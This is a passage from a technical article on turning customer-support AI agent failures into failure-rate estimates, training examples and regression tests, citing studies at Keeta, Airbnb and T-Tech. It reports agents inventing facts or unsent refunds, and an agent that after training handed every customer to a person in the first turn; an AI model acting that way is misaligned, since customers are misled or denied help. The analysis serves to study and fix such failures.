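Suppose software flags 1,000 of the 8,000 closed conversations, perhaps because the customer repeated a question, and 500 of these are failures. The other 7,000 contain 700 failures. Reviewers read 200 conversations from each group and find 100 failures in the flagged group and 20 in the other. Pooling the two samples would give a failure rate of 30%, twice the true rate of 15%. Weighting each failure by the inverse of its chance of review corrects this. A flagged conversation had a 1-in-5 chance, so each failure there counts five times. An unflagged one had a 1-in-35 chance, so each failure there counts 35 times. The estimated total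 is 100 × 5 + 20 × 35 = 1,200 failures, which is the true number.

This audit yields 120 failures to learn from, compared with 60 in the simple version. Its estimate of the total is slightly less precise, at about plus or minus 300 instead of 280, because the 20 unflagged failures are weighted so heavily. A company therefore has to decide whether it mainly wants training examples or a precise estimate.

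The weights are correct here because the company set the chances of review itself. Using the same weighting for ordinary escalations means estimating each conversation's chance of escalation from its topic, length and other recorded details. This requires assuming that the recorded details account for everything that affects both escalation and failure, and that every kind of conversation has some chance of escalation.

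Neither assumption is safe in customer support. A customer's patience affects whether she asks for a person, and the log doesn't record it. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) shows that ignoring such hidden factors makes predictions inaccurate and evaluations misleading. The second assumption, positivity, is rarely reasonable when labels are selective, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). A customer who reads one wrong answer and closes the window has no chance of escalation, and reweighting can't restore a group that is absent from the sample. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible results for cases where decision-makers know things that the data don't include. It gives a single estimate only under assumptions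 like these two.

Another approach, learning from positive and unlabelled cases, starts from the fact that a closed conversation isn't a confirmed success. The 1,300 escalated failures are the positive cases and the 8,000 closed conversations are unlabelled. The method relies on a propensity score, which *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* defines as

e(x) = P(s = 1 | x, y = 1).

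In the shop's case, e(x) is the chance that a failure (y = 1) with features x is escalated and so labelled (s = 1). Since only real failures are labelled, a conversation's chance of being labelled is its chance of being a failure multiplied by e(x). Dividing the chance of being labelled by e(x) gives the chance of failure.

The simplest version assumes that e(x) is the same for every failure. For the shop it would be the overall recall, 0.52. Dividing the escalated failures by 0.52 gives these results:

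| Kind of failure | Escalated | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck or repeating itself | 1,000 | 1,923 | 1,200 |
| Plausible wrong answer | 100 | 192 | 800 |
| Broken promise | 200 | 385 | 500 |

The estimates add up to the correct 2,500, but the mix is as wrong as before. More realistic versions let the propensity depend on the case. In the survey's example, a patient's decision to see a doctor depends on how bad the symptoms are and what the patient can afford. In the shop, the true propensity is 83% when the agent gets stuck and 12.5% when it gives a plausible wrong answer.

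Escalations alone can't reveal those percentages. A low number of escalated wrong answers might mean that the agent seldom gives wrong answers or that customers seldom notice them, and an audit can show which. Among the 60 failures in the random sample of 400, reviewers would expect to find about 35 plausible wrong answers, which would show that such answers are heavily underrepresented in the shop's escalations. With methods for unlabelled data, reviewers can learn more from a modest audit, but they still need to do one.

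### Repeat contact and surveys

Companies usually have two cheaper signals for closed conversations. One is repeat contact, which comes from the company's own records without anyone filling in a form. But customers also return for other reasons, and many people with unsolved problems never return. Suppose 480 of the shop's 1,200 unseen failures lead to another contact within two weeks, and so do 680 of the 6,800 conversations that went well, mostly because customers want an update on the same parcel. As a label for unseen failures, repeat contact would then have 40% recall and 41% precision.

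The time limit also affects which failures are counted. Marta came back after a week, so a three-day limit would have missed her. A longer limit catches more slow failures but also more harmless follow-ups. Companies that count only returns to the same chat will also miss customers who won't use the chatbot again. Gartner (2026) reported that only 27% of customers would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. That figure measures what people say they would do, but it suggests that the customers with the worst experiences may be the least likely to show up as repeat chats.

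Companies can ask customers directly through surveys, but very few customers answer. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, examined 70,450 support conversations that an online fundraising platform held through Intercom and Fin between November 2025 and April 2026. Customers rated 5.55% of them, and only 9% of those ratings were three or fewer stars out of five.

Satisfied customers seem to have been more likely to answer the survey. Potteiger used GPT-5.4, a language model, to estimate each customer's satisfaction from the text. Among customers who had reported a concrete problem, his counts imply that 6.6% of those classified as satisfied left a rating, compared with 2.0% of those classified as unsatisfied. Weighting each group by its share of all conversations raises the proportion of low ratings from 9% to roughly 14%. This correction assumes that customers in the same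 group felt the same way whether or not they left a rating, but unhappy customers who skipped the survey may have felt worse than those who answered.

If those two response rates held at the shop, about 449 customers from the 6,800 good conversations would answer, along with 24 from the 1,200 failures. Even if they all reported accurately, the survey would imply a failure rate of 5% and about 400 unseen failures, a third of the true number. Surveys can also overstate failures, since customers may give a low rating after a correct answer because they dislike the agent's manner. This may have happened in the low-rated Alibaba chats that nobody escalated.

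A model can estimate satisfaction for every conversation, but its estimates miss most unhappy customers. In Potteiger's data, the model found 31% of the low ratings, and 51% of the conversations it flagged had low ratings. The customer's tone was a worse guide. It identified a similar share of the low ratings, 30%, but only 29% of the conversations flagged this way had low ratings. One customer had paid the same donation twice, sent proof and asked politely for a refund. The model estimated four stars for the conversation, but the customer gave it one and called it "a definite run around". These weak signals are still useful for choosing which conversations to review more often, as long as the audit keeps some chance of picking the rest.

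### Customers' reactions as training data

Customers also react within the conversation, with messages such as "no, the other order" or "that worked, thanks". These comments are free and immediate, and they appear in closed conversations as well as escalated ones. Companies can collect them with simple automatic checks. *The Rage Clicks of LLM apps* (Schäfer, 2026) describes four such checks for support agents, which detect swearing, disagreement, requests outside the agent's scope and requests for more detail. Schäfer concedes that the swearing check misses most frustrated users because they don't curse.

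The best evidence on whether such reactions can train a model comes from general chat, not customer support. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used public conversations with several language models. Even finding the feedback was difficult. When GPT-4o-mini had to label every user message in a conversation, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were correctly marked. Praise was also an unreliable sign of quality, because some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request.

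The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. The simplest was to encourage answers that users had praised and discourage those they had criticised. With one set of conversations, this lowered Vicuna's score on WildBench, a test made of difficult real requests, from 26.0 to 21.3. In a more careful method, a stronger model rewrote each criticised answer to address the user's complaint, and the small models were trained on the rewrites. For comparison, other copies were trained on the stronger model's fresh answers to randomly chosen requests. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, training on the rewrites gave better results than training on the fresh answers in three of four comparisons. On WildBench it gave worse results in all four, with a score of 31.8 compared with 56.2 in one case.

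Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is better than such results suggest and that the usual method of judging it is flawed. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them. A large model fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it, while a small model's rate rose from 42.7% to 77.9%. In real conversations, feedback raised the rate from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

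They then selected cases in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and used another model to judge which answer was better. For real conversations, that model chose the corrected answer in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. A company that uses one language model to grade another could therefore discard the corrections it needed customers to provide.

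The results for planted errors are more convincing, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. In the real conversations, a model decided whether an answer had dealt with the user's complaint, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa score of 0.24, against 0.81 for planted errors). The experiments also tested whether feedback helps a model repair a given answer. Liu and colleagues tested whether training on repaired answers improves replies to new requests, which is harder to achieve. Feedback could easily help a model repair an answer without leading to better replies to new requests.

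One reason is that many complaints apply to a single person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge which feedback should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% qualified. When Marta tells the agent that she means the boots, she is correcting its understanding of her case, and an agent trained to assume every customer means the boots would get worse. But her remark that card 4417 is closed exposes a gap that will affect other customers. Support companies have an advantage over general chat services because they can check a complaint against the order, the payment and the written policy before they train on it.

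## Turning an escalated conversation into training examples

An escalated conversation is a poor training example as it stands. A model trained on the whole transcript would copy the agent's mistakes along with its good replies, and the human operator's part often depends on information the agent never had. Somebody has to pick out the decision that went wrong, replace it with a better one and check the replacement. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) describes a pipeline that does this at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta inspects the agent's conversations for failures around the clock, whether or not they escalated, but the same steps work for an escalation.

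### Saving what the agent could see

The agent makes each decision from the input it has at that moment, so the company needs an exact copy of that input. Jiang and colleagues keep the messages so far, the tool definitions, the written procedure in force at the time and the request settings. Reconstructing these later is unreliable. If the shoe shop looked up Marta's return today, the order tool would show the refund that Tomás sent to her new card, and staff might have rewritten the refunds page since.

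In a conference talk published by AI Engineer, engineers recommend logging data in the form the agent receives it. A developer can then replay the conversation as a test, using the recorded tool results instead of live calls so that the replay doesn't send the customer a second refund.

The shop needs both of Marta's chats, and finds the earlier one by searching for other contacts about the same return. The saved input for that earlier chat contains her question, the refunds page, the definition of the order tool and that week's refund routine, which required the agent to look up the return before answering. The log contains no call to the order tool.

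### The turn that caused the escalation

The turn that triggers an escalation is often just the point where the trouble became obvious, as in the Taobao chat about the buy-two-get-one-free offer. A frustration monitor like the one Wang and colleagues studied can only react after something has upset the customer, and an agent that itself decides to escalate may be reacting to a problem it caused several turns earlier.

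In one of Keeta's cases, the transfer to a person came seven entries after the agent looked up the wrong order. A customer in Saudi Arabia had paid for an order that was never confirmed. The customer named the merchant, but the agent looked up an older order from a different merchant and reported that it had been delivered. When the customer objected, the agent acknowledged the correction but then showed a card for the same wrong order, which the customer confirmed. The transfer was a sensible choice by that point, and marking it as the error would leave the wrong lookup uncorrected.

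Jiang and colleagues define the faulty turn as the earliest decision that was not acceptable at the time:

t* = min{t : aₜ ∉ A*(hₜ, c)}

Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t, hₜ is everything it could see, c is the set of procedures, tools and instructions in force, and A* is the set of acceptable actions. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the first failure from which the agent does not recover, which leaves out mistakes that the agent corrects by itself. *DeFA* (2026) adds a counterfactual test of whether a correct action was possible at that step and would have turned the failure into a success.

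In Marta's escalated chat, the suggestion that she check her statement was weak, but a better reply would have saved her only a message or two. The more serious mistake was the "ten working days" reply in her first chat. The order tool would have shown that the refund had gone out eleven days earlier to card 4417. If the agent had told her that, she could have said the card was closed, and her case would have reached an operator a week sooner. All three definitions pick out that reply, and a shop that examined only the escalated chat would never find it.

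Finding such turns takes time. Barke and colleagues had people analyse 39 failed runs of an agent serving simulated retail customers. The median run had 36 steps, and each run took 20 minutes to label on average. At that rate, the 1,300 escalated failures in the shop's example month would take about 430 hours. A language model that simply read each run found the right step in 29.9% of them. The researchers' automatic system found it in 42.7%, and its guesses were 3.8 steps away on average. That is accurate enough to tell a reviewer where to start reading, but a person would still need to check the labels before they were used for training. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes human labels as often ambiguous too.

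### Assigning a cause

Only the model's own errors should become training examples, because a model trained on other failures would learn to work around a broken tool or a bad document. Jiang and colleagues apply this rule strictly: if the earliest fault lies in a tool, they send the case to have the tool repaired, even when the model made mistakes later, because it made them with bad information. The wrong-order case may be one of these. The tool that identifies the customer's order kept returning the old one, so the model may not have been solely to blame.

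When possible, they separate the causes by replaying the saved input and changing one thing at a time, such as the model, the routine or the tool. Suppose the shop replays Marta's first question ten times and the agent skips the lookup in eight of them. The routine clearly required a lookup, so this is a model error that the shop can reproduce. The case also reveals two other faults. The order tool still lists a bounced refund as "sent", and no page covers closed cards. The shop sends these to the staff who maintain the tools and documents. They may find that a clearer routine would also fix the skipped lookup, without retraining.

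Automatic labels are a weak substitute for this work. In the retail runs that Barke and colleagues analysed, the most common cause of failure, at 33.3%, was that the agent lacked complete information about what the customer wanted. Failing to follow instructions and misreading a tool's output each accounted for 20.5%. In the researchers' breakdown of accuracy by cause, their automatic system labelled none of the incomplete-information cases correctly.

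### Writing and checking the better action

The operator's reply can rarely be used unchanged to correct the agent's turn. Tomás wrote, "I've sent it again, you'll have it by Friday," after checking a system and making a payment, neither of which the agent can do. An agent trained on that line could learn to promise refunds that nobody has sent. Someone would also have to check whether Friday was correct.

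At Keeta, a stronger language model writes a repair that changes only the faulty decision, and as little of it as possible. The repair must follow the procedure in force at the time and use only the tools and information the agent had then. For example, if a tool returned only "not picked up" and the agent told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food, the repair may remove that claim but may not add an order status from later in the log.

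The repair for Marta's first chat is a single action, a call to the order tool. It can't mention the closed card or the bounced payment, because the agent had no way of knowing about either. The shop can turn this repair into both kinds of training example:

| | Fine-tuning example | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Marta's question, the refunds page, the refund routine and the tool definitions, as saved that day | The same |
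| Answer to learn | Look up the customer's recent returns with the order tool | The same, marked as better |
| Rejected answer | None | "Refunds take up to ten working days," sent without a lookup |

Both examples end with the tool call. The real chat continued from the wrong reply, so its later messages don't show what would have happened after the right one.

Before a repair enters Keeta's training data, software checks that the input is unchanged and that any tool call is valid. A separate model then judges whether the customer-service model was at fault, whether the repair corrects the problem, whether it stays within that one decision and whether it follows the procedure in force. A repair that fails any check is discarded. Passing shows only that the action was acceptable at that moment, since nobody can know whether the rest of the conversation would have gone well. Jiang and colleagues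 don't report how often their system identifies the right cause, so a company copying the method should have people recheck a sample.

They also limit near-identical repairs, typically keeping two for repeated requests to speak to a person and five for formulaic words of comfort. Without a limit, a few common situations would take up most of the training.

### Training on a few hundred repairs

Even correct examples can damage a model when there are few of them. Jiang and colleagues trained the same version of their agent in three ways on 280 repairs. Supervised fine-tuning made it call tools continuously, and the researchers abandoned that version before the full test. With preference training, it learned to hand customers to a person in the first turn, and the share of simulated cases it passed fell from 95.17% to 15.1%.

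In the third method, which avoided the collapse, the model writes its own answer at the faulty turn. A frozen copy of the model, which also has the diagnosis and the repair, then estimates the probability of each possible next word at every point in that answer. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The resulting agent passed 94.1% of the cases and made fewer mistakes along the way than the previous version.

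The researchers blame the collapse on fitting a large model to a small set of fixed texts without anything to preserve its other behaviour. Their earlier supervised fine-tuning had worked on a set about fifty times larger. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test the obvious remedy of mixing the repairs with ordinary successful conversations. An earlier Meituan report, *Higher Satisfaction, Lower Cost* (2025), describes training that combines good and bad service dialogues and uses the bad ones for preference training or reinforcement learning. The failure at Keeta is therefore a reason not to train on a small batch of corrections alone, but it doesn't rule out preference training in general.

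### Removing personal data

Marta's record includes her name, address, order number and part of a card number. A company can mask such details or replace them with realistic substitutes. OpenAI's Privacy Filter model masks them with placeholders such as "private_person" and "private_phone". *SurrogateShield* (2026) compared the two methods on 1,123 queries to language models, which were not support chats. By an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, substitutes preserved 94.85% of the original and placeholders 81.59%.

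Substitutes seem better than placeholders for training, because a model trained on many placeholders might start writing them to customers. But the substitutes must be consistent. If card 4417 becomes 3308 in the tool result, it must also become 3308 in the agent's reply, or the agent will learn to misquote card numbers. Dates must all shift by the same amount so that the ten-day limit still makes sense. The shop should separately keep the original month, which it needs for the next step.

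### Splitting by date and writing a regression test

The shop should train on older cases and test on newer ones, because a deployed agent always faces conversations that come after its training. *bioLeak* (2026), a guide to software for biomedical data, explains that when the split is random, the training data may contain information from after the test cases, and near-duplicates in the two sets can make the test too easy.

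*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) examined systems that sort purchase records into categories. When identical items could appear in both the training and test sets, measured accuracy was 0.8 to 8.6 points too high for the models that learned from the words in each item. Splitting by date doesn't remove the problem entirely, because old items recur. On one dataset split this way, a model correctly classified 53.1% of the test items whose text had appeared in training, but only 27.1% of the others. The shop should therefore put all contacts about one case, including both of Marta's chats, on the same side of the split, and report results for familiar and new problems separately.

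A regression test has a narrower purpose, which is to check that the agent still handles a problem the shop has already fixed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tests based on real failures. A test based on Marta's case might look like this:

| Part of the test | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A returned coat arrived twelve days ago. The order tool shows a refund sent the next day to card 3308, but the bank has returned it. |
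| Simulated customer | Asks where the refund is. Says that the card is closed only after the agent names it. |
| The agent must | Look up the return before discussing when the money will arrive, and transfer the customer once it learns that the card is closed |
| The agent must not | Say that the money has arrived, or promise a payment to another card |
| Final state | The case is open with an operator, and the agent has not issued a second refund |
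| Companion test | The same question, but the refund went out yesterday to an open card. The agent should explain this without escalating. |

The simulated customer's delayed answer follows a method from Keeta, where simulated users can react only to what they have seen. Without this restriction, the customer might mention the closed card right away, and an agent that never looked anything up could still pass.

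Anthropic generally recommends checking the outcome rather than prescribing the steps, since agents often find valid approaches that the test's designer didn't expect. Here, an outcome check alone would pass an agent that transferred every customer immediately. The required lookup and the companion test prevent that. The shop should also run each test several times, because an agent that passes 75% of the time will pass three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

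The test uses a coat and a different card because the agent has already trained on the case of Marta's boots. Even so, passing it mainly shows that the shop has fixed this one problem. To find out whether the agent has improved more generally, the shop needs to test it on the later cases it kept out of training.

### Airbnb's pilot

The largest gap in this pipeline is that much of what operators know is never recorded in the log. Airbnb tried to capture this knowledge by asking operators for feedback while they worked. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 40 operators served US customers and annotated more than 5,000 cases.

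In this pilot, a language model drafted replies and an operator decided what to send, so no AI agent spoke to customers directly. The operators annotated the drafts during live work on both ordinary and difficult cases. The results are therefore evidence about operator feedback in general, not just escalations.

For each case, the operator gave four kinds of annotation:

- which of two suggested replies was better, and by how much
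- whether they would use the reply, and why
- whether the documents behind the suggestion were relevant
- what knowledge was missing, such as a policy or an unwritten practice.

Each operator annotated about 11 cases a day, and Zhao and colleagues write that these operators stayed about as productive as those who did no annotation. This is a little surprising, because the average times for the four steps, excluding the most extreme values, add up to about ten minutes a case, or nearly two hours a day. Median times were much shorter, between one and two minutes a step, and some of the recorded time may have been idle.

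Airbnb had previously collected annotations offline, using spreadsheets and a labelling tool, and took three months to update its models. The new system cut this to weeks. The researchers then compared the models in use before the pilot (the baseline), models trained further on offline annotations, and models trained further on live annotations.

| Measure | Baseline | Offline | Live | Live against baseline | Live against offline |
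|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: recall at 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 | +11.7% | +5.7% |
| Retrieval: precision at 8 | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 | +14.8% | +4.1% |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 | +8.4% | +3.2% |
| Citation | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 | +38.1% | +19.6% |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 | +3.6% | +1.6% |
| Adoption by operators | – | – | – | +4.5% | Not reported |

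The percentages are relative changes, except possibly the 4.5% for adoption, which the paper does not label as relative or in percentage points. Recall at 75 is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first 75 results, and precision at 8 is the share of the first eight results that are relevant. Helpfulness combines judgments from two language models, each of which matched Airbnb's experts about 80% of the time.

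The citation score compares the documents cited by the model (M) with those cited by a person (H):

|M ∩ H| / |M ∪ H|

If the model cites documents a and b and the person cites a, c and d, they share one document out of four, for a score of 0.25. The live score of 0.134 is still low, even though it improved the most in relative terms.

When people compared the final system's replies with the baseline's, they preferred the final system's in 60.12% of comparisons and the baseline's in 33.32%. The benefit of the annotations varied with the model. When the researchers repeated the training on other models, helpfulness rose from 0.373 to 0.636 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 0.632 to 0.644 for one with 70 billion.

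### The quality of the annotations

Human experts and a language model checked whether each annotation matched what the operator then did. For example, if an operator rated reply A higher but sent reply B, the annotation would count as inconsistent. The live annotations scored higher for consistency on all three steps that the researchers could compare.

| Annotation | Offline agreement | Live agreement |
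|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply | 0.635 | 0.832 |
| Adoption | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Relevance of documents | 0.436 | 0.923 |

In a separate study of about 2,000 cases, operators annotated either while handling the customer's message or after replying. The timing made a clear difference only to missing knowledge, where agreement was 76.5% for immediate annotations and 63.9% for delayed ones. These figures average human and machine checks, and the gap was smaller among human reviewers alone, at 76.8% against 70.3%. Tomás, for instance, would find it easier to record that the bank had returned the refund while the payments system was still open.

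In that study, agreement on the preferred reply averaged only about 67% for immediate annotations, although the operators used the same tool that had produced the earlier 0.832. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the advantage of live annotation may be smaller than the main comparison suggests, at least for preferences. They recommend recording missing knowledge at once where the channel allows a short delay and leaving the other three steps until after the reply.

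A language model then checked the annotations for answers that didn't follow their instructions and for conflicts with the operator's reply. It removed 14.3% of the examples for training the search models and 34.5% of those for training the model that writes replies. Filtering raised recall from 0.670 to 0.708 and the citation score from 0.112 to 0.131. Precision, helpfulness and correctness showed no statistically significant change.

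The unfiltered live data produced a recall of 0.670, a precision of 0.394 and a citation score of 0.112, exactly the same as the offline data. Unless this is a coincidence or a copying error, live annotation improved search and citation only when combined with the filter. The paper doesn't state whether the offline data went through the same filter, so the filter could account for the improvement in search and citation.

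Preferences alone were a risky training signal. Training only on replies that operators had rated as clearly better raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. Requiring that the operator had also adopted the reply raised the citation score to 0.137, with helpfulness at 0.718. Operators comparing two drafts may favour the one that reads better, but they have more reason to check a reply's sources when deciding whether to use it.

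Training on a mixture of old and new annotations gave 8% higher precision on older cases than training on new ones alone, and 4% higher precision on recent cases. The researchers used equal amounts of old and new data for the model that writes replies, and one part old to two parts new for the model that ranks search results. Mixing in old data is a simple safeguard for any company that adds a small batch of escalations to its training data.

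### How far the results can be trusted

The split by date was sound, with the oldest 90% of the data used for training and the newest 10% for testing. But the main test set came from the same annotation system as the live training data, with the same form and probably many of the same operators, while the offline annotations were collected in a different way. This probably favoured models trained on live annotations, especially for document relevance and citation, where the correct answer depends on what an operator chose to mark.

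The offline annotations may also have been older. If so, some of the gain would come from fresher data, and a faster offline process could achieve that part of the gain too. A fairer comparison would use equal amounts of data from the same weeks and a test set labelled by people who had worked on neither system. The direct comparison of replies depends less on the annotation form, but it doesn't help here because it included only the baseline and the live-trained system.

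The pilot was also short and covered one company, one language and a messaging channel where operators had hours to reply. In a live chat or a phone call, the customer would be waiting while the operator filled in the form. The researchers did not report whether customers' problems were solved or whether customers came back. The gain in adoption shows that operators found the suggestions more useful, but an AI agent that replies to customers directly has no operator to reject its bad drafts.

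## When the operator's reply is a poor model answer

Even a correct reply like Tomás's can teach an agent to invent facts, because it depends on information in a payments system that the agent can't open. The agent gets the same input for Marta as for a customer whose refund is merely slow: a complaint, the refunds page and an order tool that lists the refund as "sent". Operators reply differently to the two customers, for reasons the agent can't see in that input.

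### Copying someone who knows more

The theory of this problem comes from navigation tasks and simple games, not customer service. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's behaviour and the student's the "imitation gap". They show that a student trained perfectly to copy a better-informed teacher ends up with this behaviour:

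π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(S) | f(S) = o]

S is the full situation, and f(S) = o is the part the student sees. The formula means that the student learns the average of what the teacher does across all situations that look the same to the student.

Suppose 100 customers complain about a refund that the order tool lists as "sent". Operators check the payments system and correctly tell 60 of them that the bank is still processing it, 30 that it bounced, and 10 that it went to another account. An agent that sees only the order tool can't distinguish these cases. If it gave the operators' replies in the same proportions, it would be right in 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of cases. If it always gave the most common reply, it would be right in 60% of cases, but it would tell every customer whose refund bounced that the bank was still processing it.

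The averaged behaviour can be worse than a cautious alternative that the teacher never demonstrates. In one of Weihs and colleagues' examples, a player faces four doors. The first is worth 1 point but needs a code, which the player could work out by trial and error. Of the other three, one gains the player 2 points and two lose 2 points each. The teacher knows which door is good and opens it at once. A student who copies the teacher without knowing this picks one of the three at random, for an average of (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −0.67 points. In the shop, the equivalent of the first door is to ask a question or pass the case on, which operators with access to the payments system rarely need to do.

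Weihs and colleagues propose copying the teacher only where the student could have made the same choice from the information it has, and training with rewards elsewhere.

A wrong guess can also affect the rest of the conversation. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an expert who knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens the right one. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not given the prize's location, picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the chosen box always held the prize in its training data. An agent that has guessed "your refund bounced" might likewise continue as if someone had checked. The problem shrinks when the model's input reveals the hidden fact, so the shop's best remedy may be to give the agent the payment status.

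Hidden information can also be a problem when a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself, as Keeta's agent did. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, describes an experiment in which giving the copy that acts as teacher extra information lowered scores by up to 17% in relative terms for models that reason before answering, but helped models that answer directly.

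*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence from customer service at ByteDance. After fine-tuning on human replies alone, a commercial model's overall score fell from 67.04 to 64.92 out of 100. The share of replies with a serious business risk, such as promising too much, rose from 31.1% to 39.5%, and the share with invented or misused facts rose from 23.7% to 28.1%. The test cases were chosen because they invite such errors, so these rates would be lower in ordinary traffic. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of hidden information from the effect of other flaws in the replies.

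### Other defects in operators' replies

Many replies report an action that the agent can't take or a fact that was only temporarily true. In *Before the Ticket*, Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026) trained an assistant for users of Purdue University's research computers on past help-desk tickets. An engineer might have written "I've added you to the standby queue" or reported that a machine was under maintenance. A language model rewrote the first kind of reply as instructions for requesting the change. Text rules then removed 632 of 13,324 examples that still claimed an action or reported a temporary state. An earlier, narrower set of rules had missed about 3% of such answers.

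Other replies leave out the work that solved the problem. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) found that some technicians at a Romanian government agency's internal IT desk wrote only "solved" as the resolution and attached the database fix as a note. Collecting the notes raised the share of tickets that contained such a fix from about 0.7% to 9%. *RAFT* (2026) reports that some closed tickets record no meaningful investigation because the customer stopped replying. Alibaba's chat logs are missing some screenshots and operator messages. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a language model scored an operator as passive because of these gaps, while a human reviewer could tell that the operator had been helping.

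Recording operators' screens fills some of these gaps. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how T-Tech, whose systems handle support for a bank, logs clicks, form entries and the visible customer data alongside the chat. Even with a full log, an operator's choice isn't always a correction. An estimated 37.2% of T-Tech operators' rejections of a model's suggestions reflected personal preference or optional steps.

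Operators also use stock text. *A practical approach to dialogue response generation in closed domains* (2017) describes Amazon operators who copied and pasted ready-made "blurbs". A blurb may fit the case only loosely, and a model trained on thousands of copies of it may use it by default. Having the agent choose from a list of approved blurbs might be safer than training it to write them.

Exceptions are harder to deal with, because a good decision can look like a broken rule. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) reports a survey of 303 people, who were not operators, about a shop that accepts shirts back only in their original condition and a customer whose shirt arrived torn. Of the respondents, 72.7% would accept the return, while the language models usually refused. Fine-tuning the models on human decisions and the reasons for them brought their decisions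 closer to people's judgments, even in new situations. Fine-tuning on decisions alone worked less reliably. An operator who takes back a torn shirt rarely writes down why, so an agent trained on the reply might learn that the condition of a shirt doesn't matter.

Rules also change. Barezi and colleagues left out 19,714 older tickets because many concerned retired machines. According to *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), agents can often cope with old documents if they are clearly dated and a current rule exists. But when the researchers deleted the clause that named the team responsible for one kind of request, most of the agents sent every such request to a team named only in a retired note. Using an old reply for fine-tuning is even riskier, because the trained model has no date to check.

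Some replies are wrong. A manual review at T-Tech suggested that operator errors affected at most about 5% of the replies inspected. Other replies are correct but lack detail. Alibaba's operators made less effort with frustrated customers, and paying operators by volume encourages haste.

### Checking a reply claim by claim

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues at T-Tech (2026) used operators' replies without copying them, by splitting each reply into factual claims and checking which ones the agent could have known. Their agent answers questions about a referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. It can look up applications, offers and rules but can't change anything, so it is less risky than an agent that issues refunds.

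The checker, a language model, compared each claim with the knowledge base and the customer records available to the agent. It found full support for 74.8% of 8,680 claims. Only 54.8% of the 2,760 replies had nothing unresolved, because a reply contained about three claims on average and a single unsupported claim was enough to fail it. An operator's unjustified question to a customer also counted against the reply.

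The checker flagged about 2,190 claims as lacking full support. Roughly 1,130 of them depended on missing or incomplete customer records, 580 on general rules that no document contained, and 480 on support procedures, such as whether the company could reconsider a decision. The researchers had tuned the checker to miss as few gaps as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. In a test on 100 examples, it found 90% of the real gaps, but only 66% of its warnings were correct. If those rates held for the full set, about 18.5% of the claims lacked full support, rather than the 25% the checker flagged.

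People reviewed the unsupported claims before changing anything, because of the false alarms and because the operator may have been wrong. Software grouped similar claims and showed an editor five examples from each group. In one case, an operator had told a customer that the status of an offer would update within 96 hours. The checker found no source for this, so the editor added the rule to the knowledge base. For other groups, developers extended the agent's tools or changed its instructions. Editing took about five days and tool development about a week.

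The share of supported claims and questions rose from 60.0% in a pilot to 75.9% with the revised knowledge base. The increase can't be attributed entirely to better documents, because each round used different replies and the checker's instructions also changed. Some records were still available only to operators, and the researchers didn't aim for 100%.

### How the reward works

The supported claims became targets for reinforcement learning. For each of 4,270 past conversations, an open-weight model called Qwen3.6-27B wrote eight attempts at the next reply, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. The score was

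R = min(1, p(0.3 + 0.7c) + r) × w_rule × w_traj

Suppose one of the shoe shop's customers asks where a refund is. The operator replies with five facts: the date the parcel arrived, the date the refund went out, the card it went to, the ten-day limit and the news that the bank has returned the money. The last fact came from the payments system, so it isn't a target. The agent's attempt correctly gives both dates, the card and the amount of the refund, but also invents a claim that the bank has accepted the payment.

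| Term | What it measures | Value for this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| p (precision) | Support for the agent's claims in what it looked up during this conversation | 4 of 5 claims = 0.8 |
| c (coverage) | How many of the operator's supported claims the attempt includes | 3 of 4 claims = 0.75 |
| r (retrieval) | 0.2 × p × the share of the necessary knowledge-base sections that it opened | 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16 |
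| w_rule | 0.4 + 0.6(1 − v), where v adds up the weights of broken rules | One broken rule with a weight of 0.2: 0.88 |
| w_traj | A penalty for very long or badly formatted output | No penalty: 1 |

The score is therefore

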